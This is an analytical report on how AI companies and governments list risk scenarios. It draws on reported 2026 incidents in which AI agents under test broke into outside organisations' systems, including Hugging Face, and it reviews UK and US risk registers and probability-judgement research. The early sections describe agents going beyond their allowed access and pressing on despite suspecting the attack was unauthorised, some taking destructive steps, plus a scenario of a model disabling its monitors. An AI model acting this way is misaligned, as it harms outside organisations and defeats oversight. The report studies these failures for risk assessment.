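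Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 test runs from its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six in which models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner. The models mostly treated the real systems as part of a simulation. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, the model did not know that the affected company existed. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by the end of July had noticed anything.

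The European Commission reacted cautiously at first. On 31 July senior officials said that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). The Commission's expert advisers held a special meeting on 9 October about "incidents of loss of control of models", according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg. The Commission would say only that it was still assessing the companies' replies, according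 to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Where the published lists would have put it

Some of the public lists could have held part of the OpenAI incident.

| List | What it could have recorded | What it would have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's 2025 scenarios | An automated break-in at a well-defended company | An attack with no one seeking ransom or valuable secrets |
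| Meta's 2026 scenarios | An AI system that disables its monitors | Harm to an outside organisation, since the new outcomes stop at the loss of oversight |
| SaferAI's nine scenarios | An attack on an organisation with valuable data | Any attacker other than people or states |
| NIST's draft threat profiles | Nothing | The whole event, because every profile needs a malicious actor |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI's three dimensions | A misaligned model, in a test with reduced safeguards, that can find and exploit weaknesses | Nothing essential, though somebody would still have had to write the scenario |

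Meta's 2025 entry comes surprisingly close, but only because Meta left the attacker out. It would also have led the company to the wrong safeguards. Refusing dangerous requests and closing suspicious accounts can stop a criminal customer, but not a model that the company itself is running in a hacking test. Deterring gangs would not prevent such a model from getting into a hospital's network and shutting it down, which would put patients in the same danger as the ransom attack.

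The Shanghai framework fits best because its "threat source" doesn't have to be malicious. It can also distinguish between the two companies' incidents. Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, so "human error" would be a reasonable threat source for them.

Under the EU Code, the incident arguably belonged to both loss of control and cyber offence. Experts quoted in Tech Policy Press's *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators* warned that it illustrated both risks at once. If a company assigns the two risks to different teams, each team may assume that the other is handling attacks by uncontrolled models. Victims may not be able to classify the event either. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, Hugging Face believed for five days that it was under criminal attack. If OpenAI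 had not come forward, the incident might have entered the statistics as a crime, and companies that build scenarios from such records would have drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

The Code's timetable leaves another gap, because the full assessment comes before a provider places a model on the market, and OpenAI never planned to market the research model that did most of the damage. A company could follow that timetable exactly and still have no scenarios for its most capable model while running hundreds of copies of it.

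It is also unclear who would have owned the entry. An OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was. The law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) concludes that someone must own an agent's boundaries before it begins to act. With a named owner, the team would have known whom to tell, though this would not have guaranteed a better response.

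### The model as the threat actor

A company could keep the actor field and write "the model" in it. It would then have to describe the model's skill, resources and intent.

When the threat actor is the model itself, the skill field is easy to fill in because assessors can test the model directly, which they can't do with a criminal gang. But the entry then adds little to a capability score. Assessors also can't measure uplift, which is the difference between what an actor can do with the model and without it, because there is no actor without the model.

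The developer provides most of the model's resources, such as computing time, tools and network access. OpenAI found that agents using exceptionally large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident. A provider can check and reduce a model's resources, but it can only guess at a gang's. In this respect, the entry is more useful to its owner than an ordinary threat-actor scenario.

Intent is the hardest part of these incidents to describe. Neither company's evidence quite shows a model deliberately trying to cause harm. Anthropic saw no sign of a model "pursuing a goal of its own". The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get a test result. Some wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but carried on. Other agents refused to join, and a few took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. An assessor describing the intent of "the model" would have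 to choose between copies that behaved in opposite ways.

The model's behaviour also depends heavily on the setup it runs in. In a test OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Criminals may change their plans when circumstances change, but few people would say their motives had weakened that much because they switched software.

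SaferAI's formula starts with the number of actors, which is also hard to determine. The OpenAI incident had 700 attackers if each agent counts separately, two if each model does, and one if the whole group does. Unless the other factors change to match, the estimated harm could vary 700-fold. The agents also shared what they found, so when one succeeded, the others quickly benefited. It would therefore be wrong to treat them as 700 independent attackers or as a single attacker with a fixed plan.

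It seems better to leave the actor field empty and replace intent with a measured propensity, meaning how often a model does something under stated conditions. In Anthropic's review, for example, the rate was six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Nobody could calculate a comparable figure for criminals. However, the rate depends both on how often a test environment had a way out and on how the models behaved once they found it. A company could therefore lower the rate by closing every opening, without changing the models.

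The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents of this kind and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth, including the "motives" behind the agents' behaviour. Such logs could help by supplying the two parts of the rate separately.

### Whether similar incidents must be reported

The AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI informed the Office about the Hugging Face incident. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

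The wider legal dispute suggests why that could happen. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a company puts a model on the market or into service. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, from the European policy institute cep, points out that the main model was unreleased and the test internal, and asks whether the Act has a gap by design. But GPT-5.6 Sol, to which Greenblatt attributes roughly 5% of the activity, was available in Europe, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that OpenAI therefore had a duty to report. If the duty depended on that model's involvement, the same attack by the unreleased model alone might have fallen outside the rules, although it would have harmed Hugging Face almost as much.

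The harm might also be too small or of the wrong kind to count as a serious incident under the Act. According to DLA Piper (2025), the definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Many of these terms are vague or undefined, so a lawyer could reasonably argue either way about a break-in that exposed a few hundred rows of data.

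Some lawyers would read the exemption narrowly. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, sets out arguments for and against applying the Act to models that a company uses only internally. In a summary of that memorandum, Apollo Research argues that the exemption ends with any deployment, including an internal one. This argument would be strong if an unreleased model caused harm while helping a company's engineers with daily work, but it is weaker for these incidents because Article 2(8) expressly mentions testing.

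The Commission may not need to settle the reporting question first. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, though legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such research. If the Commission pursues this argument, a company's list of scenarios could become evidence of what it foresaw. OpenAI has said that it neither instructed nor foresaw the agents' actions, according to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026). The later disclosure about what a team had seen in May makes OpenAI's statement harder to rely on. But the Code asks only for "appropriate" scenarios, so the Commission would still have to show why this scenario belonged on the list.

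### Manipulation and harm without an attack

Unlike the laboratory incidents, harmful manipulation often has no beginning, victim or end. At the third meeting of their taskforce, the Code's signatories discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios involving chatbots, applications and widely distributed AI-generated content. CADE reports that developers would use these scenarios to guide tests that simulate real-world conditions.

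All three examples describe a channel but don't specify who is manipulating whom. A chatbot can mislead people without any human manipulator, simply because it has learned that users like agreement. But the Code's definition requires "targeting", and a chatbot that slowly confirms its users' false beliefs may not be targeting anyone.

The channels also differ in how easily a company can test them. For a chatbot, researchers can compare people's beliefs before and after a conversation, but widely distributed content may affect each reader too little for a trial to detect. Suppose AI-written articles change the votes of 0.5% of the 10 million people who see them. Those 50,000 votes could decide a close election. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a shift in an evenly divided electorate, a trial would need about 157,000 people in each of its two groups. A trial with 1,000 in each group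 would almost certainly miss this effect, and a company might wrongly conclude that the scenario was harmless.

Murray and colleagues designed SaferAI's method with manipulation and loss of control in mind, as well as cyberattacks and biological weapons. They do not claim that it suits more diffuse risks that depend on cascading effects over time, such as labour-market disruption.

Their formula is hard to apply when thousands of employers replace staff with AI, because there is no attacker to count. Each employer has made a lawful decision, and it would be odd to call that a successful "attempt". The harm per decision is also hard to estimate. Ten clerks who lose their jobs in a good year may soon find others, but they may not if every other office in the city is also cutting staff. A scenario about one employer would leave out the combined effect of many employers cutting staff at once,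 which is what makes the risk serious.

### A register with mixed entries

A company can keep all these risks in one register. NIST's example of a well-written scenario describes builders accidentally cutting a cable, and Meta's 2026 list already includes both human attackers and failures of control. Three invented entries show what a mixed register might look like.

| Entry | What starts it | Likelihood | Harm to record | Possible evidence |
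|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang uses the model to shut down a hospital's network | A criminal's attempt | Attempts per year and chance of success | Deaths beyond those expected without AI | Trials with and without the model |
| A model under test breaks into an outside company | A test run | Runs per year and rate of break-ins | All the damage | Contained tests and incident logs |
| AI displaces workers faster than they can find new jobs | No single event | Near certain on a small scale, unknown on a large one | Lost earnings over several years | Employment figures |

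Each entry is understandable on its own, but a risk manager would struggle to rank them because a gang's attempts, a model's test runs and a gradual change in employment have no common unit. Murray and colleagues value numerical estimates partly because they allow comparison of AI risks with one another and with risks in other industries. They cite the US aviation rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours. A regulator can apply that limit to an engine or a wing because failures of either are counted per flight hour.

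Expressing each risk as a multiple of a baseline also fails, because without AI the risk that a model will escape from a test is zero. Recording the additional harm per year, in deaths or money, would make the first two entries roughly comparable. It would help much less with the third, because economists would disagree about how many of the lost jobs to attribute to AI, let alone to one company's model.

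Managers may give most of their attention to the entries with the firmest numbers, which will usually be the ones about familiar attackers. A company could reduce this risk by ranking entries only against others of the same kind and deciding openly how much effort each kind deserves. That decision would be a matter of judgement, and companies could reasonably differ on it. Leaving out every entry without a threat actor would make the remaining entries easier to compare, but it would have excluded the break-ins at Hugging Face and three other organisations.

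## National risk registers and experiments on incomplete lists

Governments have kept registers that mix attacks with accidents for much longer than AI companies have. Britain's National Risk Register, first published in 2008, covers terrorism, floods, power failures and disease. Outside reviewers have examined the British register and a similar American assessment of bioterrorism. Psychologists have also tested how people judge a list when some of its items are missing.

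### One scenario for each risk

The British register is the public version of the classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). For each risk, a government department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely extremes. A House of Lords committee that reviewed the system in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) called the scenario a subjective judgement, somewhere between the worst possible outcome and the most likely one.

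Officials use the same kind of scenario for every risk so that they don't compare the best case of one with the worst case of another. They explain this in an internal guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) released as evidence, and describe the assessment as "pragmatically selective". A risk qualifies if it has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year, or if there is credible evidence that attackers have the intent and capability and that the country is vulnerable. It must also be serious enough to challenge central government. Officials try to avoid including several scenarios with very similar consequences, so a single flood or cyberattack scenario may represent many similar ones.

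This makes the list much shorter. The 2019 assessment had about 130 risks, while the 2026 register has 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Officials can also set aside a proposed risk because its description is too specific to assess or because there isn't enough evidence. They keep such risks under review, but requiring enough evidence could exclude many of the worst AI scenarios.

In the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2025*, departments score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, and each likelihood band is about five times higher than the one below. For an attack, assessors weigh the attackers' intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, then express the combined likelihood as one percentage. Threat-actor entries in AI registers usually cover intent and capability but often leave out the target's vulnerability.

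The published chart's likelihood scores for attacks and accidents are not directly comparable, because officials assess attacks over two years and accidents over five. A cyberattack with a 3% chance over two years gets a 3 for likelihood. An accident with the same yearly probability has about a 7% chance over five years and gets a 4. The government uses the shorter period for attacks because threats change faster than natural hazards.

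### What Covid-19 showed about a single scenario

The UK government had ranked a pandemic among the country's most serious risks for years, but its scenario was an influenza-like illness. In a House of Lords (2023) debate, the committee's chair recalled advice that a coronavirus pandemic might lead to up to 100 deaths. About 211,000 people had died by the time of the debate.

The government has argued that plans for influenza and for other diseases that spread through the air would overlap considerably. This is a fair defence of planning around one scenario, since hospitals would need beds and staff in either case. But the low estimate for a coronavirus gave officials little reason to ask where the influenza plan would not fit. A reviewer who checked only whether the register had a pandemic entry would have missed this problem.

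The scoring scale can also hide how bad a scenario is. Hilton objected in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, submitted to the Lords committee, that scales capped at five points downplay high-impact risks, and that the influenza scenario depended partly on what was reasonable to plan for. On the 2025 scale, the top band for deaths begins just above 1,000, so an event that killed 1,100 people would get the same score for deaths as one that killed 211,000.

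### What the reviewers recommended

The government commissioned an engineering review of the 2019 method in January 2021. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience* describes how a single scenario can mask cumulative risk, because one risk can take many forms with very different likelihoods and impacts. Suppose the register contains a cyberattack that closes every hospital in a region, with a 1% chance. If five smaller, independent attacks are also possible, each with a 10% chance, the chance that at least one of the five happens is about 41%. A manager who sees only the severe scenario would think an attack on hospitals was unlikely.

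The Academy also questioned whether preparing for the worst case prepares a country for milder and more probable versions. Different forms of the same risk can need different responses. It made 13 recommendations, including:

- a range of scenarios for each risk
- a separate process for chronic risks, which build up gradually
- a study of how risks depend on one another
- less reliance on likelihood, and more on impact and preparedness
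- more outside experts, and less secrecy.

The Academy's last and most radical recommendation was to test a chart that plots impact against preparedness instead of likelihood. This would help with risks whose probability nobody can estimate, but a government with limited money still has to consider likelihood when deciding whether to prepare for a flood or a less probable war.

The House of Lords committee focused on secrecy. It found that most scrutiny came from people inside government or appointed by it, and that some members of a scientific partnership that reviewed the assessment lacked clearance to see all of it. After reading one of the two classified versions, the committee concluded that much of the information should be public. Meta's reasons for withholding its pathways resemble the government's, but unlike the committee, Meta's readers have not seen what was withheld.

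The committee also wanted less emphasis on predicting individual events. Professor Tim Watson, a cybersecurity researcher, told it that listing specific dangers is useful, but optimising for them often damages a country's general ability to cope. A hospital that spends its whole budget on preventing ransomware attacks may have nothing left for paper records and spare equipment, which would also help after a fire or a software failure.

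### What changed

In March 2022, ministers agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report in the UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022). The Academy reported that officials had implemented many of its recommendations for the 2021/22 assessment. Its findings also fed into the 2023 assessment and register, according to the University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* (2023).

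Officials now update the assessment when evidence changes, instead of every two years, and have moved chronic risks into a separate analysis. They publish more than before, but they still group some sensitive risks and show only each group's average position on the chart. Two attacks with impact scores of 1 and 5, if grouped together, would appear as a 3.

The government also says it now uses multiple and varied scenarios, as the Academy recommended, but the public version has changed less than this might suggest. Only five of the 65 numbered items on the 2026 chart have more than one scenario. Flooding has three, while a pandemic still has one. The full entries can describe other variations but don't give them their own scores.

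The pandemic scenario is now much broader and covers "disease X", an unknown pathogen that causes symptomatic infection in up to half the population. The government gives the scenario a 5–25% chance over five years and the highest impact score.

A risk's score can change because of further analysis, even when the risk itself has not changed. The 2025 register rated the failure of water infrastructure as "minor", the lowest of the five levels. A year later the government rated it "catastrophic", because further analysis had found much larger effects on essential services. Corrections like this are a good reason to review old entries as well as look for new ones.

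### AI in the 2026 register

The latest edition came out on 14 July 2026, a week before the first of that month's AI laboratory incidents became public. It adds seven risks, including attacks on water systems and police computers, according to Defence Online (2026). The government treats AI mainly as making existing risks worse. According to its guide, AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and lower the barrier to entry.

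Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the new water entry, in which an unspecified malicious actor disrupts a water company and recovery could take several months. The government gives this a 5–25% likelihood and a moderate impact. The entry is far more specific about the harm than about the actor, which suits emergency planners, who need to know how many people will lack water. It is less useful to an AI company deciding whose misuse to test for. The likelihood rating would also stay at 5–25% if AI raised the likelihood from 6% to 24%.

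The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) lists AI as one of 26 chronic risks, alongside climate change and skills shortages. Departments must explain how chronic risks affect the acute risks they own. Classing AI as chronic works reasonably well for job losses or the slow spread of false information, but a model that breaks into another organisation's network is a sudden event and needs an emergency response.

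In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next national register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. In a written answer titled *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister, Jarvis (2026), did not promise that it would, but said that the technology department's own AI risk register included them. None of the additions listed in the official guide to the 2026 edition of the national register concerns loss of control, so planners who rely on that register may not prepare for it.

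### The American bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security completed a much more mathematical assessment of a single kind of risk, bioterrorism. It covered 28 biological agents and used an event tree, a diagram in which each branch is one way events could continue. The tree had 17 stages, from the attackers' decisions to the authorities' detection of an attack. Experts estimated the probabilities at each stage, and the department combined these with models of the consequences.

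A tree of this size produces far more scenarios than anyone could read. With only two branches at each stage, 17 stages would give 131,072 paths for each agent, or nearly 3.7 million for all 28. The tree solves part of the selection problem, since nobody has to choose nine paths in advance, but it requires a very large number of estimates, many about decisions that nobody has observed.

The US Department of Homeland Security asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review its method for assessing bioterrorism risk. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the Council's committee concluded that the department should not use the assessment for decisions until it had corrected its deficiencies. The committee also advised against extending the method to chemical and radioactive threats.

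The main objection was that terrorists, unlike pumps or valves, can observe a country's defences and change their plans. The department had expressed its uncertainty as probability ranges, but a range doesn't solve this problem if it stays the same after the defences change.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose attackers choose route A 60% of the time, with a 50% chance of success, and route B 40% of the time, with a 40% chance, so 46% of attacks succeed overall. A new safeguard then cuts route A's chance of success to 10%.

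| Assumption about the attackers | Successful attacks after the safeguard | Fall in successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| They choose the routes as often as before | 22% | About half |
| They all switch to route B | 40% | About one-eighth |

An assessor who kept the old choices would greatly overestimate what the safeguard achieved. The same error can occur in a company's register, and SaferAI's models would not reveal it because they hold defences constant.

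The committee proposed methods that treat attackers as people pursuing their own aims. In a decision tree, the analyst would assume that attackers choose the option that best serves those aims, instead of giving each choice a fixed probability. In a defender–attacker model, the defender first chooses where to spend money, the attacker sees this and picks the most damaging response, and the analyst looks for the spending that minimizes that damage. Game theory lets each side anticipate the other's choices. The committee also wanted a simpler model, and asked the department to stop reporting risks only relative to one another, because this hid their absolute size.

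These methods require analysts to decide what attackers want and how much they know, but real attackers may have poor information or follow habit. A model that assumes perfectly informed attackers can lead a government to neglect clumsy ones, who may be much more common.

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) partly defended the department's approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. Bennett worked for the department, so the paper is the closest thing to an official reply, although it appeared in an academic journal. They argued that an event tree can represent the defender's uncertainty about what attackers will do, and that no single method is likely to be enough. They are right that a probability can describe somebody else's choice, but the department would still have to re-estimate that probability whenever it changed the defences, and the committee's objection was strongest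 on this point.

### Missing branches

An event tree or a register can help readers only with the events it includes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied whether people notice omissions. They gave participants a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Participants estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch.

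Other participants received a diagram with three of the six named branches removed. If they had noticed the omission, they would have moved the missing causes into "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of them.

| Diagram | Average share given to "all other problems" | Share expected if nothing had been overlooked |
|---|---|---|
| All six named branches | 7.8% | Not applicable |
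| Starting system, ignition and vandalism removed | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Battery, fuel system and other engine problems removed | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The expected figures come from the answers of people who saw the full diagram. In the first shortened version, participants transferred about a sixth of the missing probability, and in the second a little over a quarter. They assigned the rest to the branches they could still see.

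Experienced car mechanics also largely failed to notice what was missing. Telling people to think about omissions helped only somewhat. People also gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Splitting a cyber scenario into five entries while leaving manipulation as one may therefore make cyberattacks seem more important without adding any evidence.

Later researchers found the same effect but disagreed about the reason. In *An Availability Bias in Professional Judgment*, Dubé-Rioux and Russo (1988) tested hospitality managers on a restaurant's problems and attributed much of the effect to causes that didn't come to mind. Hirt and Castellan (1988), in *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm*, argued that people may instead interpret the remaining categories more broadly. Someone who sees no branch for the battery could reasonably put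 a flat battery under "starting system". That person hasn't forgotten the cause, so the experiment exaggerates the mistake.

Fox and Clemen (2005) offered a third explanation in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*. They found that people tend to start by dividing probability equally among the listed categories and then adjust too little. Equal shares would be about 14% each with seven categories and 25% with four. This would explain why how a list is divided matters even when people know the subject well.

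Under all three explanations, a short register can mislead its readers, but the remedies differ. If people forget causes, a taxonomy can remind them. If they stretch categories, clearer definitions should help. If they start by giving each category an equal share of the probability, an organisation could ask two groups to judge the same risks using different lists, and investigate where their answers differ.

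The researchers in the experiments knew which branches they had removed from the diagram, and they could draw on decades of experience with cars that failed to start. Nobody has a complete diagram of how advanced AI could cause harm, so an assessor can't calculate how much a list of eight or nine scenarios leaves out.

### Added detail

A detailed scenario can mislead people in a different way. Under the rules of probability, two things can't be more likely to happen together than either is alone:

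P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Adding detail to a scenario cannot make it more probable. For example, a hospital network failure is at least as probable as one caused by a criminal gang with the help of an AI model.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people often judge a specific description to be more probable than a general one that includes it. In their best-known problem, they described a politically active woman named Linda and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

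Another of their experiments is closer to a risk assessment. In 1982 they divided 115 professional forecasters at a conference into two groups. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. The average estimate (geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47%, more than three times as high, for the more detailed event.

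Critics have mostly focused on the Linda problem. Some people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", in which case their answer is not a mistake. The wording also matters. When Fiedler (1988) asked how many of 100 women like Linda fitted each description, the share of people who broke the rule fell from about nine in ten to about two in ten.

Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) designed experiments together to try to settle a disagreement that Hertwig and Kahneman had aired in print. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* they reported that asking for numbers of people did not always remove the conjunction error, and they still differed over why. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) repeated this work and reached a similar conclusion in *Frequency Estimation and Semantic Ambiguity Do Not Eliminate Conjunction Bias, When It Occurs*.

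The forecasting result is harder to explain by wording, but it can be interpreted more favourably. The two groups saw different questions, so no one contradicted themselves. The first group may not have thought of an invasion of Poland as a reason to suspend relations. In that case, the detailed scenario reminded the second group of a real possibility, and the mistake was the first group's low estimate for the broader event. Tversky and Koehler (1994) later developed this idea in *Support Theory*, arguing that people usually judge an event more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen.

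A vivid entry in a register can therefore help assessors discover risks but mislead them when they rank those risks. To check for this, assessors can also estimate the probability of the broader event. If they give a ransom attack on a hospital a 5% chance, but any serious disruption to that hospital a 3% chance, at least one estimate must be wrong. Breaking the scenario into steps, as SaferAI did, also helps, because each extra step multiplies the overall probability by at most one.

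### A probability for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick dealt with missing entries by adding a scenario for "everything else" and giving it a probability. Every possible event then falls under some scenario, so the list is complete by definition. Analysts can still disagree about how likely the unlisted events are, but no longer about whether the list is missing something.

They suggested using experience to estimate this. If many reactors have run for many years without an unlisted accident, the probability of one is probably low. The argument is sound, but it needs a lot of experience. If nothing unlisted has happened in *n* similar years, the highest yearly probability *p* that is still compatible with the record at the usual 95% level satisfies:

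(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

After 20 years without an event, *p* could still be almost 14%. To show that it was below 1 in 100,000, the British threshold for including a risk, an assessor would need about 300,000 years without one. Reactors of similar design can accumulate experience in parallel, but AI developers replace their models every few months, so a safe year with an old model is weak evidence about the next one. The record also isn't free of such events, because several of the public lists would have missed the break-ins of July 2026.

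In the fault-tree experiments, people given almost this exact task set the figure too low, so expert judgement may not be a reliable alternative. SaferAI avoided the task by setting its "leak" term for missing causes to zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

The probability given to "everything else" also has to change whenever somebody edits the list. Suppose a company sets it at 10% and then recognises a new scenario with a 4% chance. If the new scenario was part of that 10% and can't overlap with the rest of it, the remainder should fall to 6%. But the discovery may also show that the company's search was worse than it thought, which would be a reason to raise the remainder again. No formula can determine how much weight to give each consideration.

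Even a good probability would be of limited use, because nobody can test for an undescribed event or say how much damage it would do. "Disease X" is more practical because the British government, without knowing which pathogen it will be, can use past pandemics to estimate how often they occur and how many people might fall ill. An entry for "an unknown failure of an AI model" would have no such record to draw on.

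The government prepares for events it has failed to imagine by planning for consequences that many risks share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, and by building capabilities that work whatever the cause. This approach doesn't rely on a probability for those events. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients without its computers is better protected against an attack by a gang, a runaway AI model and a faulty software update, even if only the first is on any list of risks.
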